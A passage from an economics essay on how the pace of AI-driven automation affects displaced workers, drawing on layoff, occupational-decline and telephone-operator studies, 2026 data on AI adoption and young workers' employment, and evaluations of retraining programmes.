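Schmieder and colleagues also found that pay stayed low partly because displaced men moved to employers that pay everybody less, and in recessions they moved to even lower-paying ones. Pay also depended on the length of the gap between jobs. Men who started a new job straight away took a pay cut of about 5 percent and made up most of it over time. Those who were out of work for one to three months took a cut of about 10 percent and were still down about 6 percent after five years. Gaps of more than three months brought larger and more lasting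 cuts.

If part of this link is causal, Levy Yeyati's model understates the cost of waiting, because a longer queue in the model delays a worker's next job but doesn't make it a worse one. The model also leaves out the loss of skills tied to the old job or industry, which he notes may be the same at any speed of displacement. The American and German results suggest that the lasting loss from a layoff depends heavily on when the layoff happens.

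Trade has been another source of sudden shocks. Levy Yeyati cites research on trade liberalisation and import competition, including work by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, which found that workers keep moving between jobs long after the initial shock. Whether this is a good precedent for AI depends on how AI removes jobs. Imports hit whole firms and industries, and the towns that depend on them. New technology more often changes the work of some people within a firm that stays in business. An AI system that eliminated all the jobs at a small town's call centre would resemble import competition more than one that cut some accounting jobs at every company in the country.

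### When attrition is enough

The more people leave an occupation anyway, the more layoffs attrition can replace. Suppose an occupation employs 1,000 people, and 8 percent of them leave each year to retire, change career or stop work. If firms cut 50 jobs (5 percent) in a year, they hire 30 people to replace some of the 80 who leave, and lay off nobody. If they cut 150 jobs (15 percent), they hire nobody and still have to lay off 70 people.

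If each year a share q of workers leaves and employment falls by a share d, firms need to lay off d − q of the workforce when d is larger than q, and nobody otherwise. The next table applies this to an occupation that shrinks from 1,000 jobs to 500 and then stays there. It counts hiring over 13.5 years, the time the slowest decline takes, and rounds numbers of people to the nearest ten. Without the decline, firms would have hired about 1,080 people in that time.

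| Yearly decline | Years to reach 500 jobs | Layoffs | People hired over 13.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 13.5 | 0 | 300 |
| 8 percent | 8.3 | 0 | 210 |
| 15 percent | 4.3 | 230 | 370 |
| 30 percent | 1.9 | 370 | 460 |

If the pace rises from 5 to 8 percent, no existing worker loses a job. A rise from 8 to 15 percent causes 230 people to lose their jobs, and a rise from 15 to 30 percent adds another 140. The benefit of a slower pace therefore depends on where an economy starts, and is greatest just above the rate at which people leave anyway.

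Eight percent a year is a plausible rate of retirement and resignation among settled workers. Jacobson and colleagues found that in the Pittsburgh area between 1977 and 1987, about 13 percent of workers with four or more years' service left their firm each year. Half of those who left retired and a third were displaced, so between 8 and 9 percent of these workers retired or resigned each year. Newer staff left far more often, at 24 percent a year among those with two or three years' service and 80 percent among those with less than one. Some of the retirements may have been a response to the decline of local industry. The figures also count people who changed employers but stayed in the same occupation, so the rate for a whole occupation is probably lower than the rate for a firm.

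The rule also assumes that every firm shrinks at the same pace. Suppose instead that a 5 percent decline comes from one firm in ten cutting its staff by half while the rest stay the same size. If 8 percent of workers at every firm leave without being laid off, the shrinking firms must lay off 42 percent of their workers, or 42 of every 1,000 people in the occupation. The other firms hire 72 people in the same year, so some of those laid off may find similar work quickly, but they have still been laid off. Davis and von Wachter note that firms that shrink by 30 percent or more do so mostly through layoffs.

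Even gradual automation can lead to layoffs when an occupation disappears altogether, because fewer people leave each year as the occupation shrinks. Of the two countries that each automate one million jobs, the slow one does so over twenty years, cutting 50,000 jobs a year. At first 80,000 people leave each year, so no layoffs are needed. After seven and a half years the number leaving falls below 50,000 and layoffs begin, reaching a total of about 310,000 by the end. The fast country, which automates the jobs over two years, lays off about 920,000 people.

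If laid-off workers lost as much as the men in Davis and von Wachter's American sample, and unemployment stayed below 6 percent in the slow country but went above 8 percent in the fast one, workers would lose about 0.4 million years of earnings in the slow country and about 2.6 million in the fast one. The fast country has three times as many layoffs, and each laid-off worker loses twice as much, so preventing layoffs accounts for more of the difference than the better job market does.

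### Shrinking occupations in Sweden

In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) studied people in occupations that declined over about three decades. They compared the 1986–87 and 2018–19 editions of a US government handbook covering hundreds of occupations to identify those in which American employment had fallen by more than 25 percent, such as typists, telephone operators and welders. They then matched these to occupations in Swedish records, which cover the entire population. In 1985, 13 percent of Swedish employees worked in an occupation that later declined.

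The economists followed people who were aged 25 to 36 in 1985 until 2013 and compared those in declining occupations with others of the same sex, age, education, income and county. People in declining occupations earned about 5 percent less in total over those years and spent about 2 percent less time in work. When the economists compared people in similar occupations and industries, the earnings gap was about 2 percent and the gap in working time about 1 percent. The lowest-paid third within each occupation lost 8 to 11 percent of their earnings. Unemployment accounted for roughly a third of the lost working time and retraining for just under a tenth.

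Edin and colleagues suggest that losses were smaller than in mass layoffs partly because employers could manage the decline through retirement and reduced hiring, which let people change jobs without time out of work. They warn that such estimates should be compared across studies with care. The comparison is difficult because the mass-layoff research measures the average loss among people who lost their jobs, while the Swedish average includes everyone who began in the occupation, even those who kept their jobs throughout or moved to better ones.

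Over twenty years, displaced American men in Davis and von Wachter's sample lost an average of 11.9 percent of the earnings they could have expected. If between one in six and two in five of the Swedish workers had lost that much and the rest had lost nothing, the average loss would be 2 to 5 percent, which is what Edin and his co-authors found. The Swedish losses could therefore be smaller because gradual decline leads to fewer layoffs, rather than because each layoff does less harm. Either explanation would support the first premise, but they point to different remedies.

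These declines were also very slow. Over 28 years, employment in the affected Swedish occupations grew by 20 to 40 log points less than in others, leaving them roughly 18 to 33 percent smaller than if they had kept pace. That is about one percent a year, well below any likely rate of attrition. The study is good evidence that workers cope with change at that pace, but it doesn't show what would happen at 5 or 15 percent a year. Sweden also had strong unions and spent heavily on helping people find new work, although the same economists found similarly modest, if less precisely estimated, losses in the United States.

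### American telephone operators

Operators in early American telephone exchanges connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced most operators with mechanical switches in over half of the US network, one city at a time. Callers in a converted city then dialled their own calls on new telephones. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses company archives and thousands of local newspaper articles to date the change in each place. Most of the analysis covers 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940.

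After a city changed over, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators dropped by 50 to 80 percent. Ordinary attrition could not have absorbed this drop, because even if 30 percent of operators had left every year, the company would have had to lay off or transfer another 20 to 50 percent.

Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to trace the women who already had these jobs from one census to the next, because many had changed their names on marriage. The researchers compared operators with very similar working women, both in the same city and in cities that had not switched. Ten years later, the operators in cities that had switched were less likely to be operators, less likely to be working at all and, if they did work, more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation. Some had found other jobs in the telephone industry. Older operators were among those most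 likely to have left the workforce.

Young women who came of working age after the change fared much better. Their employment rate did not fall, because more of them became typists, secretaries or food service workers. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that local wages had dropped much as these women took other jobs. They also found that most of the extra secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before, and they take this as evidence that firms found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire.

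In manufacturing towns and in cities hit hard by the Great Depression, however, other jobs were scarce, and the loss of operators' jobs seems to have outweighed the growth of other work. Typing and food service happened to be growing elsewhere and gave workers somewhere to go, so cities without such jobs had less capacity to adjust.

The transition took two decades for AT&T and the country, but an operator in any one town saw most of the jobs in her trade disappear more or less at once. National adoption figures can therefore make a change look gentler than it is for workers who look for jobs only near home. One advantage of the staggered transition was that the country's operators were never all looking for work in the same year.

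### Adjustment through new generations

Adão and colleagues describe a pattern similar to the operators' in much larger changes. They compared American men's occupations after 1900, when electricity and the assembly line transformed manufacturing, with those after 1980, when computers and communications technology spread. For each period, they ranked occupations by how closely these were tied to the industries that used the new technology most, and followed employment and pay for about forty years.

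In the manufacturing transition, employment in the occupations it favoured rose quickly, and older and younger men moved into them to a similar extent. After 1980, the pay advantage of computer-related occupations rose quickly, but their share of employment hardly grew until after 2000, when younger workers accounted for all of the growth. One explanation is that the new factory jobs in 1900 involved tasks much like those men already did in other occupations, whereas the work that computers favoured in 1980 was less familiar.

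These findings measure how fast workers move towards new work, not the losses of workers whose old jobs vanished. They are still relevant to the speed of displacement, because a fast wave of layoffs could leave experienced workers with few places to go even while firms elsewhere complain that they cannot find staff. In the model, the welfare loss from a slow transition is about a third smaller when workers can move in response to pay than when those already in work cannot move at all.

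In a later summary, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2025) conclude that equipping workers with relevant skills will be essential if all of them are to benefit from AI. Their own historical evidence gives some reason to doubt that all workers will benefit, since older men did not switch to computer-related work after 1980 even though its higher pay was a strong incentive.

### Slow trends that arrive in recessions

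Job losses that look gradual over twenty years may be concentrated in a few of them. A firm that has put off replacing a department with software may go ahead when sales fall and it has to cut costs. Some economists argue that routine jobs, such as clerical and assembly work, have tended to disappear this way, with most of the losses in recessions and few of the jobs coming back afterwards.

Layoffs in general bunch together in time. Among long-serving American men at larger employers, Davis and von Wachter found that the share losing their jobs in mass layoffs rose from 1.9 percent in 1980 to 5.0 percent in 1983. From 1980 to 1985, about 16 percent of the men who held such jobs in 1979 lost them in mass layoffs.

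Attrition protects workers much less when job losses come all at once. Suppose an occupation of 1,000 people is due to lose 5 percent of its jobs a year for five years, and 80 people leave it each year. If the decline is even, firms need no layoffs. If firms instead replace everyone who leaves for four years and the whole drop comes in the fifth, they have to cut 226 jobs that year. Eighty people leave, and about 146 are laid off. The true number might be higher, because people are less likely to resign when there are few other jobs.

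The layoffs then come during recessions, when each one costs the worker about twice as much as it otherwise would. Even in Sweden, where the long-run decline was slow, Edin and his co-authors found that people in shrinking occupations suffered larger losses during the deep recession of the early 1990s and the milder one of 2008. An average AI adoption time of ten or fifteen years would be less reassuring if most of the job cuts fell in one or two bad years.

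### How much of this is speed?

None of this research isolates the effect of the speed of job loss. In a recession, firms also sell less and have fewer jobs to offer, so the doubling of workers' losses between good years and bad ones reflects both crowding and weak demand.

Blank and Maghzian estimate that each extra percentage point of job destruction costs job losers 1.2 percent of their previous pay each year for six years. Among employers with at least 50 workers, the yearly rate of job destruction rose from 11.6 percent in 1979 to 18.3 percent in 1983. An increase of that size would imply an extra loss of about 8 percent a year, or half a year's pay over six years. This suggests that crowding accounts for roughly a third of the 1.4-year gap in lost pay between layoffs in good and bad times. The share would be larger if crowding reduced pay for longer than six years, and smaller if some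 of the extra job destruction was easy to absorb.

It is unclear whether a wave of AI layoffs would be easier or harder on workers than a recession. Firms that automate because it is profitable may be growing and investing, and their demand for other workers could keep the loss per displaced worker well below 2.8 years of earnings. But some of the jobs lost in a recession return when sales recover. Automated jobs do not, and the people who held them would more often have to change sector, as the Pennsylvania factory workers with the largest losses did.

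The comparison between mass layoffs and slow occupational decline is weaker still, because it sets American and German men in large firms against Swedish workers of both sexes. The studies also cover different decades and count the affected workers differently. The telephone study comes closer to holding conditions fixed, because the same technology arrived in similar cities at different dates. But nearly every smaller city switched all at once, so the study compares different dates of change, not different speeds. A clean test would need comparable places that automated the same jobs at different paces. The evidence supports two narrower claims quite well: long-serving workers lose a great deal when a firm lays them off, and they lose more when many others are losing their jobs too. The claim that a slower pace prevents many of the layoffs follows mostly from arithmetic.

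### People whom firms never hire

Attrition protects existing workers partly by shutting out people who would have joined the occupation. These people seldom appear in research on job loss, because it follows people who already had jobs. The Swedish study, for example, follows workers who were already in their occupations in 1985. Its main sample leaves out someone who left school in 1995 and found no opening in a declining trade, so the small losses it finds do not include all the harm from the decline.

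The size of this hidden loss depends on the comparison. In the occupation that shrinks from 1,000 jobs to 500, a 5 percent yearly decline leaves 300 openings over 13.5 years, while a stable occupation would have had 1,080. Most of this large loss for newcomers occurs at any speed because the occupation ends up half as big. A 15 percent decline leaves 370 openings over the same period. The slower decline therefore means about 70 fewer openings and about 230 fewer layoffs. Some of the 370 openings would go to people whom the same firms had laid off a few years earlier.

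A decline of 8 percent a year, the fastest possible without layoffs, is the worst for newcomers. Firms hire nobody for more than eight years, and the burden falls on people who leave school in that time. A policy aimed only at preventing layoffs would push firms towards this outcome. Spreading the same decline over 13.5 years would still avoid layoffs and give each year's school leavers some chance of a job.

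Workers are usually harmed less when a job they might have taken disappears than when they lose one they have held for ten years, because newcomers have not yet built up skills and pay that depend on one employer. The best evidence comes from telephone operators. Only about 2 percent of young working women were operators, but turnover was so high that automation may have closed off a first job for 10 to 15 percent of the most affected age groups. Those groups were still as likely to work as their predecessors, though some women ended up in worse-paid work, such as food service. Women who were already operators suffered lasting losses. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, add that people in the 1920s and 1930s wrongly feared the lost opportunities would never return.

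That reassurance depends on other occupations hiring. Schmieder and colleagues point to research showing that people who enter the labour market in a recession, when few employers are recruiting, also suffer lasting losses of earnings, partly because they start at lower-paying firms. Young women who could no longer find work as telephone operators could become typists because employers were still hiring typists. If AI led firms to cut hiring in many entry-level occupations at once, a slow decline would protect people in work much better than those looking for their first job. Whether this is happening is a question for current data on young workers.

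## How fast AI is changing employment

How fast AI displaces workers depends on how quickly models improve, firms adopt them, and jobs disappear as a result. In 2025 and 2026, models improved quickly and workers were quick to use them, but this had little effect on total employment. It may have had a larger effect on the employment of young workers.

### Progress in the models

The most detailed evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks in 2026 at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic has recently progressed on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

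The main measure of how fast Anthropic's models are improving is the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the same data give 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR's staff guess that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

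Well-specified tasks are only part of most jobs. Tawil describes two tests that gave very different results in the spring of 2026. In one, expert judges rated answers from OpenAI's GPT 5.4 as good as or better than those of experienced professionals 83 percent of the time. In the other, the Remote Labor Index, the best AI system matched human quality on only about 4 percent of freelance projects that would take a person several days. Newer models may have closed part of that gap.

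### Use at work

In 2024, Bick, Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans about generative AI. Of those with jobs, 23 percent had used it for work in the previous week and 9 percent used it every working day. Counting from each technology's first mass-market product, generative AI had spread at work as fast as the personal computer (PC), but overall use, which includes use at home, had spread faster. On these figures, Levy Yeyati's remark that workplaces adopted generative AI faster than PCs is slightly too strong.

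The comparison also overstates how much AI has changed firms so far. Employers had to buy PCs, install them and train people to use them, whereas a chatbot runs on a computer the worker already has. The people surveyed in 2024 reported time savings equal to 1.4 percent of all working hours.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later survey of how much workers use AI in particular jobs. The survey covered about 5,000 American adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Workers were shown the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did, and which of those they regularly did with AI.

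Bick and colleagues describe AI adoption as widespread but shallow. More than 20 percent of workers use AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70 percent do in only one in six. The share using AI is above 20 percent for two in five tasks and above 70 percent for none. People doing nearly the same work therefore differ a great deal in whether they use it. Bick and colleagues also found that people who use AI for one task tend to go on to use it for others. If that is because they learn from the first task, adoption will deepen as workers gain experience, even if the models stop improving.

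Adoption speed is usually measured as the years it takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of eventual use. This can't yet be calculated for AI because nobody knows what eventual use will be. Use by 35 percent of workers for a task today would mean adoption is half complete if it ends at 70 percent, and about a third complete if everyone eventually uses AI for that task. The survey also counts only workers who use AI to help with their work, so it misses work that firms have handed over to AI entirely.

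### The mix of occupations

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the occupations it could do best would shrink as a share of all jobs. Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale track changes in the mix of occupations with a dissimilarity index, the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the mix of an earlier date. If clerical work fell from 20 to 18 percent of jobs, while care work rose from 10 to 11 percent and building work from 5 to 6 percent, the index would be 2 percent.

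The Yale researchers reported in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that the American labour market had been broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The mix of jobs was changing faster than in the past, but Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* quotes them as saying that the difference was not large and had begun before AI was widely used at work. Their update of 14 October 2026 reached much the same result, finding no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

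This is good evidence against mass displacement so far, but the index is a crude measure. If occupations that employ a tenth of all workers lost a tenth of their jobs, and everyone affected found other work, the index would rise by only one point. It would not move at all if firms stopped hiring young accountants and kept more of the older ones.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) track employment using payroll records from ADP, an American company that runs payrolls for other firms. They followed the same firms each month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at a time. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, a rating of how far a language model could do or speed up the tasks in a job.

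Employment in these firms rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that there is no sign of widespread displacement.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI mostly to do tasks for them, not to help them do the tasks.

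A slowdown in hiring reduces employment among 22- to 25-year-olds sooner than in any other age group. Everyone in the group turns 26 within four years, so the number in work falls as soon as firms recruit fewer newcomers, even if they lay nobody off. Young workers' employment is therefore a sensitive early sign of change, but a poor measure of how many people have lost jobs.

The gap has grown steadily without accelerating. It was 15 percent in July 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and widened by about 4 points over the next 11 months. That is about 0.4 points a month, compared with nearly 0.5 before July 2025. METR's estimate implies that progress at one leading developer roughly doubled over the same period, so employment has not closely followed AI capability, at least not within a year.

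Two studies of new graduates seem to conflict. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that employment among graduates in the most AI-exposed subjects fell by 5 percentage points at the start of their careers, and earnings by 13 percent. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment among all recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. The unemployment rate was nearly two points higher when it included those who wanted a job but were not looking, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

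Both results could be right. Only some graduates studied heavily exposed subjects, so their losses can disappear in an average across all graduates. A graduate who expected to work for a software firm but takes a job in a shop also doesn't count as unemployed. The Census paper attributes part of the fall in earnings to moves into lower-paying sectors.

According to a SIEPR brief, researchers have found a drop in the hiring of young people in AI-exposed jobs in both Britain and the United States. This is similar to the pattern in the payroll data.

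### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

White-collar work in the United States shows how hard it is to identify the cause of job losses. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, or about 0.6 percent a year, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo helped to found. The researchers extended the 2005–2019 growth trend to the present and concluded that there are about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend implies, mostly because firms have not hired people.

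The researchers say AI may not explain the whole gap. Interest rates rose sharply from 2022, and many firms had hired far more people during the pandemic than they later needed. Both changes reduced white-collar hiring at about the time ChatGPT appeared, and extending a trend line cannot separate their effects from AI's. The studies in the SIEPR brief find that hiring of young, exposed workers fell from 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year, so any decline that began earlier needs another explanation.

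Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or account for how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates. It has also kept widening long after rates peaked. But it shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education. This could mean that graduates are doing worse for reasons unrelated to AI, or that AI harms young workers by taking over graduate work. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the decline.

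Comparisons between firms that adopt AI and firms that do not can mislead about its effect on employment, because firms choose whether to adopt it. A firm that adopts AI may already be expanding or looking for ways to cut costs, and either would affect its hiring even without AI.

The exposure ratings are uncertain as well. Bick and colleagues found that such ratings explain between 5 and 53 percent of the variation in actual AI use across occupations, depending on the rating. Clerical workers tend to score high on exposure but use AI less than predicted. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five exposure measures and found that they differed most on jobs that people often call at risk, such as telemarketing, tax preparation and writing.

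Company announcements are an even weaker guide. A firm cutting staff because of poor sales may attribute the cuts to AI because that sounds better to investors, while another may keep quiet about AI to avoid upsetting its employees. Even an honest count of layoffs due to AI would miss most of the effect in the payroll data, which comes from firms hiring fewer people.

### A few years or several decades

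"We Must Act Now", a July 2026 statement whose signatories include sixteen Nobel laureates, warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It does not forecast job losses. Anton Korinek, one of its organisers and an economist on leave at Anthropic, said in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, and that AI "may give us only a few years".

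The people Tawil calls patient expect AI to take several decades to spread. He divides their case into three parts: what models cannot yet do, how unreliable they are, and how slowly organisations change. On the last, they point out that factories had to be redesigned before they could make full use of electric power, which took more than forty years. A modern insurer faces obstacles too, because its customer records are in several incompatible systems, its staff need licences, and nobody knows who is liable when an AI system makes a mistake.

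Progress in 2026 has weakened the patient view's argument about AI's abilities more than its argument about organisations. AI's test scores have risen fast, but its use at work is shallow and its effect on employment is small, as someone with the patient view would expect.

Slow adoption of AI protects staff at established firms only while those firms keep their customers. New companies can build their work around AI from the start, without having to move records or reorganise departments. Tawil cites an experiment in which early-stage start-ups randomly chosen for training on uses of AI earned 1.9 times as much revenue as similar companies that were not. He reports that people in the alarmed camp expect such firms to speed up job losses by taking business from established ones.

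### How gradual progress could cause sudden job losses

In the Google DeepMind paper *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) show how this kind of competition could turn steady improvement in AI into abrupt unemployment. Their example has six coders and six writers, who each score 9 in their own skill and 1 in the other. A team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores in the two skills, so its weaker skill holds it back. A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of coders and writers has 5. Such a team can therefore compete with copies of an AI model that scores 4 in both skills, although each copy is more than twice as competent as any of the people working alone.

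How well the members coordinate also matters. With competence L, firm size m and a coordination score c, output per member is

L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

Larger teams gain from dividing up the work but lose time to coordination. If the coordination score, c, is below 1, output per member peaks when the firm has 1.75/(1−c) − 1 members. The specialists have a score of 0.75. The table applies the formula to the specialists' best team and to firms that use only AI, each at its best size.

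| Firm | Competence | Coordination | Best size | Output per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | 5 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 13.8 |
| AI copies | 4 | 0.80 | 7.8 | 12.2 |
| AI copies | 4 | 0.85 | 10.7 | 13.7 |
| AI copies | 4 | 0.86 | 11.5 | 14.1 |

In a simplified example with twelve specialists, a person will work for no less than 1 unit of pay, and a copy of the AI costs 1 unit to run. As AI coordination improves from 0.80 to 0.85, each copy produces about 12 percent more, but all twelve specialists keep their jobs. Just above 0.85, AI-only firms become cheaper than human ones, the human firms close, and specialist employment drops from twelve to zero. Someone watching only employment would have seen no change until then.

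Jobs can also disappear gradually in the model. If people and AI already work in the same firm and the AI gets better at the tasks themselves, the firm smoothly cuts its specialists from 4.58 to none (the model allows fractions of a worker) as the AI's skill scores rise from 3 to about 3.3. Employment falls suddenly when AI competes from outside the firm.

The cliff depends on strong simplifications. All human teams in the example are alike, so AI overtakes them all at once, whereas real firms differ in skill, costs and customers and would fail at different times. The cliff also depends on the lowest wage people will accept. In an earlier version of the example, people accept as little as a quarter of a unit, and the arrival of AI about as capable as the average person cuts specialists' pay from 4.15 to 2.90 but leaves everybody in work. The model does not include time, so "sudden" refers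 to a small change in capability. AI-only firms would still need time to raise money and win customers. Imas and his co-authors call these outcomes scenarios, not forecasts.

Their model attributes the calm so far to today's AI models being good at tasks but poor at coordinating with one another. They cite tests in which teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks. The index behind METR's estimate mostly measures performance on well-specified tasks, which is closer to competence than to coordination. Even if the estimated doubling is right, it is weak evidence of how near any such threshold might be.

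### What a calm record can rule out

Gradual adoption would also produce a quiet start, even without a threshold, as Levy Yeyati's S-shaped curve illustrates. Suppose that AI will eventually automate 35 percent of work, as he assumes, and that firms have so far completed 1 percent of that change. The next table gives the share of the workforce displaced each year on his slower path, where the change takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent complete, and on his faster one, where it takes 4.4 years.

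| Year | Slower path (percent of workforce) | Faster path (percent of workforce) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 8.6 |

The faster path would displace about one million people in the United States in the first year. This would be hard to detect because US employers lay off millions of people every quarter in ordinary times, and harder still if firms shrank mostly by not hiring. The displacement would be obvious by the fourth year, but little time would be left to prepare.

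The faster path cannot have reached its 1 percent mark in late 2022, because it would then have displaced more than a tenth of American workers by late 2026, and no data show this. A slow transition that began in late 2022, or a fast one that is only starting now, would fit the data equally well. Fairlie and Wu suggest that 2026 may be the first year in which firms used AI widely enough for an effect on new graduates to be detectable, and the ADP records end in June. Most months of the speed-up that METR estimates are too recent for firms to have reorganised around it.

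AI may also affect some occupations sooner than others, rather than changing the whole economy along a single curve. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, expects the overall change to take years and probably decades, with some individual roles changing quickly and at different times. American telephone operators went through something similar, one town at a time. If Berger is right, national figures could stay stable indefinitely while workers in one occupation after another faced a fast transition. The harm would depend partly on whether many occupations were hit in the same few years, which current data cannot show in advance.

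## How much retraining can do, and how quickly it can grow

When AI shrinks an occupation faster than people leave it, the outcome for its workers depends on how many of them can move into other work each year. The third premise of the argument is that this number, called adjustment capacity, is limited, but governments and firms can raise it. Levy Yeyati lists the scarce inputs to retraining: instructors, training places, credentials, counselling, help with moving, and time. Governments and firms can add most of these, though not immediately. They have much less control over whether other employers are hiring.

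### The narrowest stage of each route

Suppose a region wants to retrain laid-off office workers as nurses. Its colleges can teach 1,000 people a year, its hospitals can supervise 600 trainees on the wards, and 800 nursing jobs fall vacant each year, so it can move 600 people a year into nursing. Doubling college places would not raise that number, while doubling ward supervision would raise it only to 800, because there would be no more vacancies to fill.

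If a route into new work has p training places, s supervised placements or licences and v vacancies a year, it can carry no more people than the smallest of the three. Adjustment capacity is the total over all routes:

Z = Σ min(p, s, v)

Most displaced workers move straight to a similar job without taking a training course. Their moves depend only on the number of vacancies and how quickly workers and employers find each other. Spending on training raises the labour market's capacity to adjust only where training is the main constraint. Help with moving house eases a different constraint by letting workers fill vacancies in other towns.

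### What public programmes have achieved

The main American programme operates under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) of 2014. Local job centres help people look for work and pay for some of them to take courses. One part of the programme serves "dislocated workers", mostly people who lost their jobs in a layoff or plant closure and are unlikely to return to their old occupation.

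Starting in November 2011, the U.S. Department of Labor ran a national evaluation of the same services, then provided under an earlier law. In 28 randomly selected areas, staff randomly assigned people who qualified for help to one of three groups. The first group could use every service, including funded training. The second could get individual help from staff, such as career counselling and skills assessments, but no funded training for 15 months. The third could use only the basic services open to every job seeker.

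Over 30 months, people with access to funded training earned no more than people who had only staff help. The evaluators called this result inconclusive because the two groups got similar amounts of training. Half of those with access to funding took a course, compared with 41 percent of those without it, who used their own money or found other funding. If a course raised a trainee's pay by $3,000 a year, a nine-point difference in enrolment would produce an average gap of only $270. A clearer result is that only about two in five people who trained for a particular occupation found a job in it.

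Staff help had a clearer effect. In government earnings records, people who got it earned 7 percent more over three years than those limited to basic services. In a survey, they earned 20 percent more over 30 months. The lower figure is probably more reliable, since the records cover everyone in the study and do not rely on memory. The extra help averaged only 27 more minutes of one-to-one time per person.

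Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 for workers who lost jobs because of imports. Its benefits included long courses and extended income support. Evaluations of it conflict sharply. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) describes a 2012 evaluation in which participants almost caught up with similar unemployed workers after four years, but did not recover the pay they had missed while training. The evaluators put the net loss to society at $53,802 per participant.

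Benjamin Hyman reached a much more favourable result in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2022), a US Census Bureau working paper. Some government investigators approved far more applications than others, and workers could not choose their investigator. Hyman used this near-random variation and the earnings records of 300,000 workers to estimate the effect of approval. Approved workers earned $50,000 more over ten years, partly because more of them stayed in the labour force. Such support may therefore prevent some of the permanent exits that make a fast transition so damaging.

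The two evaluations differ partly because Hyman followed people for ten years instead of four, and partly because the 2012 study covered the Great Recession and may have compared workers who differed in unrecorded ways. Hyman's design handles this last problem better, but his estimate applies most directly to borderline cases, where the choice of investigator decided the outcome. The yearly gains had also disappeared by the tenth year, although Leibenluft notes that they faded only in states where training was short. For a worker on average pay, $50,000 would make up a good part of the loss that Davis and von Wachter found among long-serving men.

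### Training tied to an industry

The best results come from programmes that prepare people for particular jobs in one industry, such as computer support or health care, and work closely with the employers who hire for them. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) re-examined four randomised evaluations of eight such programmes, with 6,465 participants. Access was decided by lottery, and the table shows how much more those given access earned than those turned away.

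| Evaluation | Length of training | Gain in second year | Latest gain measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance (four providers) | 2 to 32 weeks | 14 percent | 12 percent, after six to seven years |
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study (three providers) | about 2 to 20 weeks | 29 percent | no later data |
| Year Up | 1 year | 39 percent | 34 percent, in year 5 |
| Project Quest | 1 to 3 years | slightly negative, as most were still studying | 15 percent, in year 11 |

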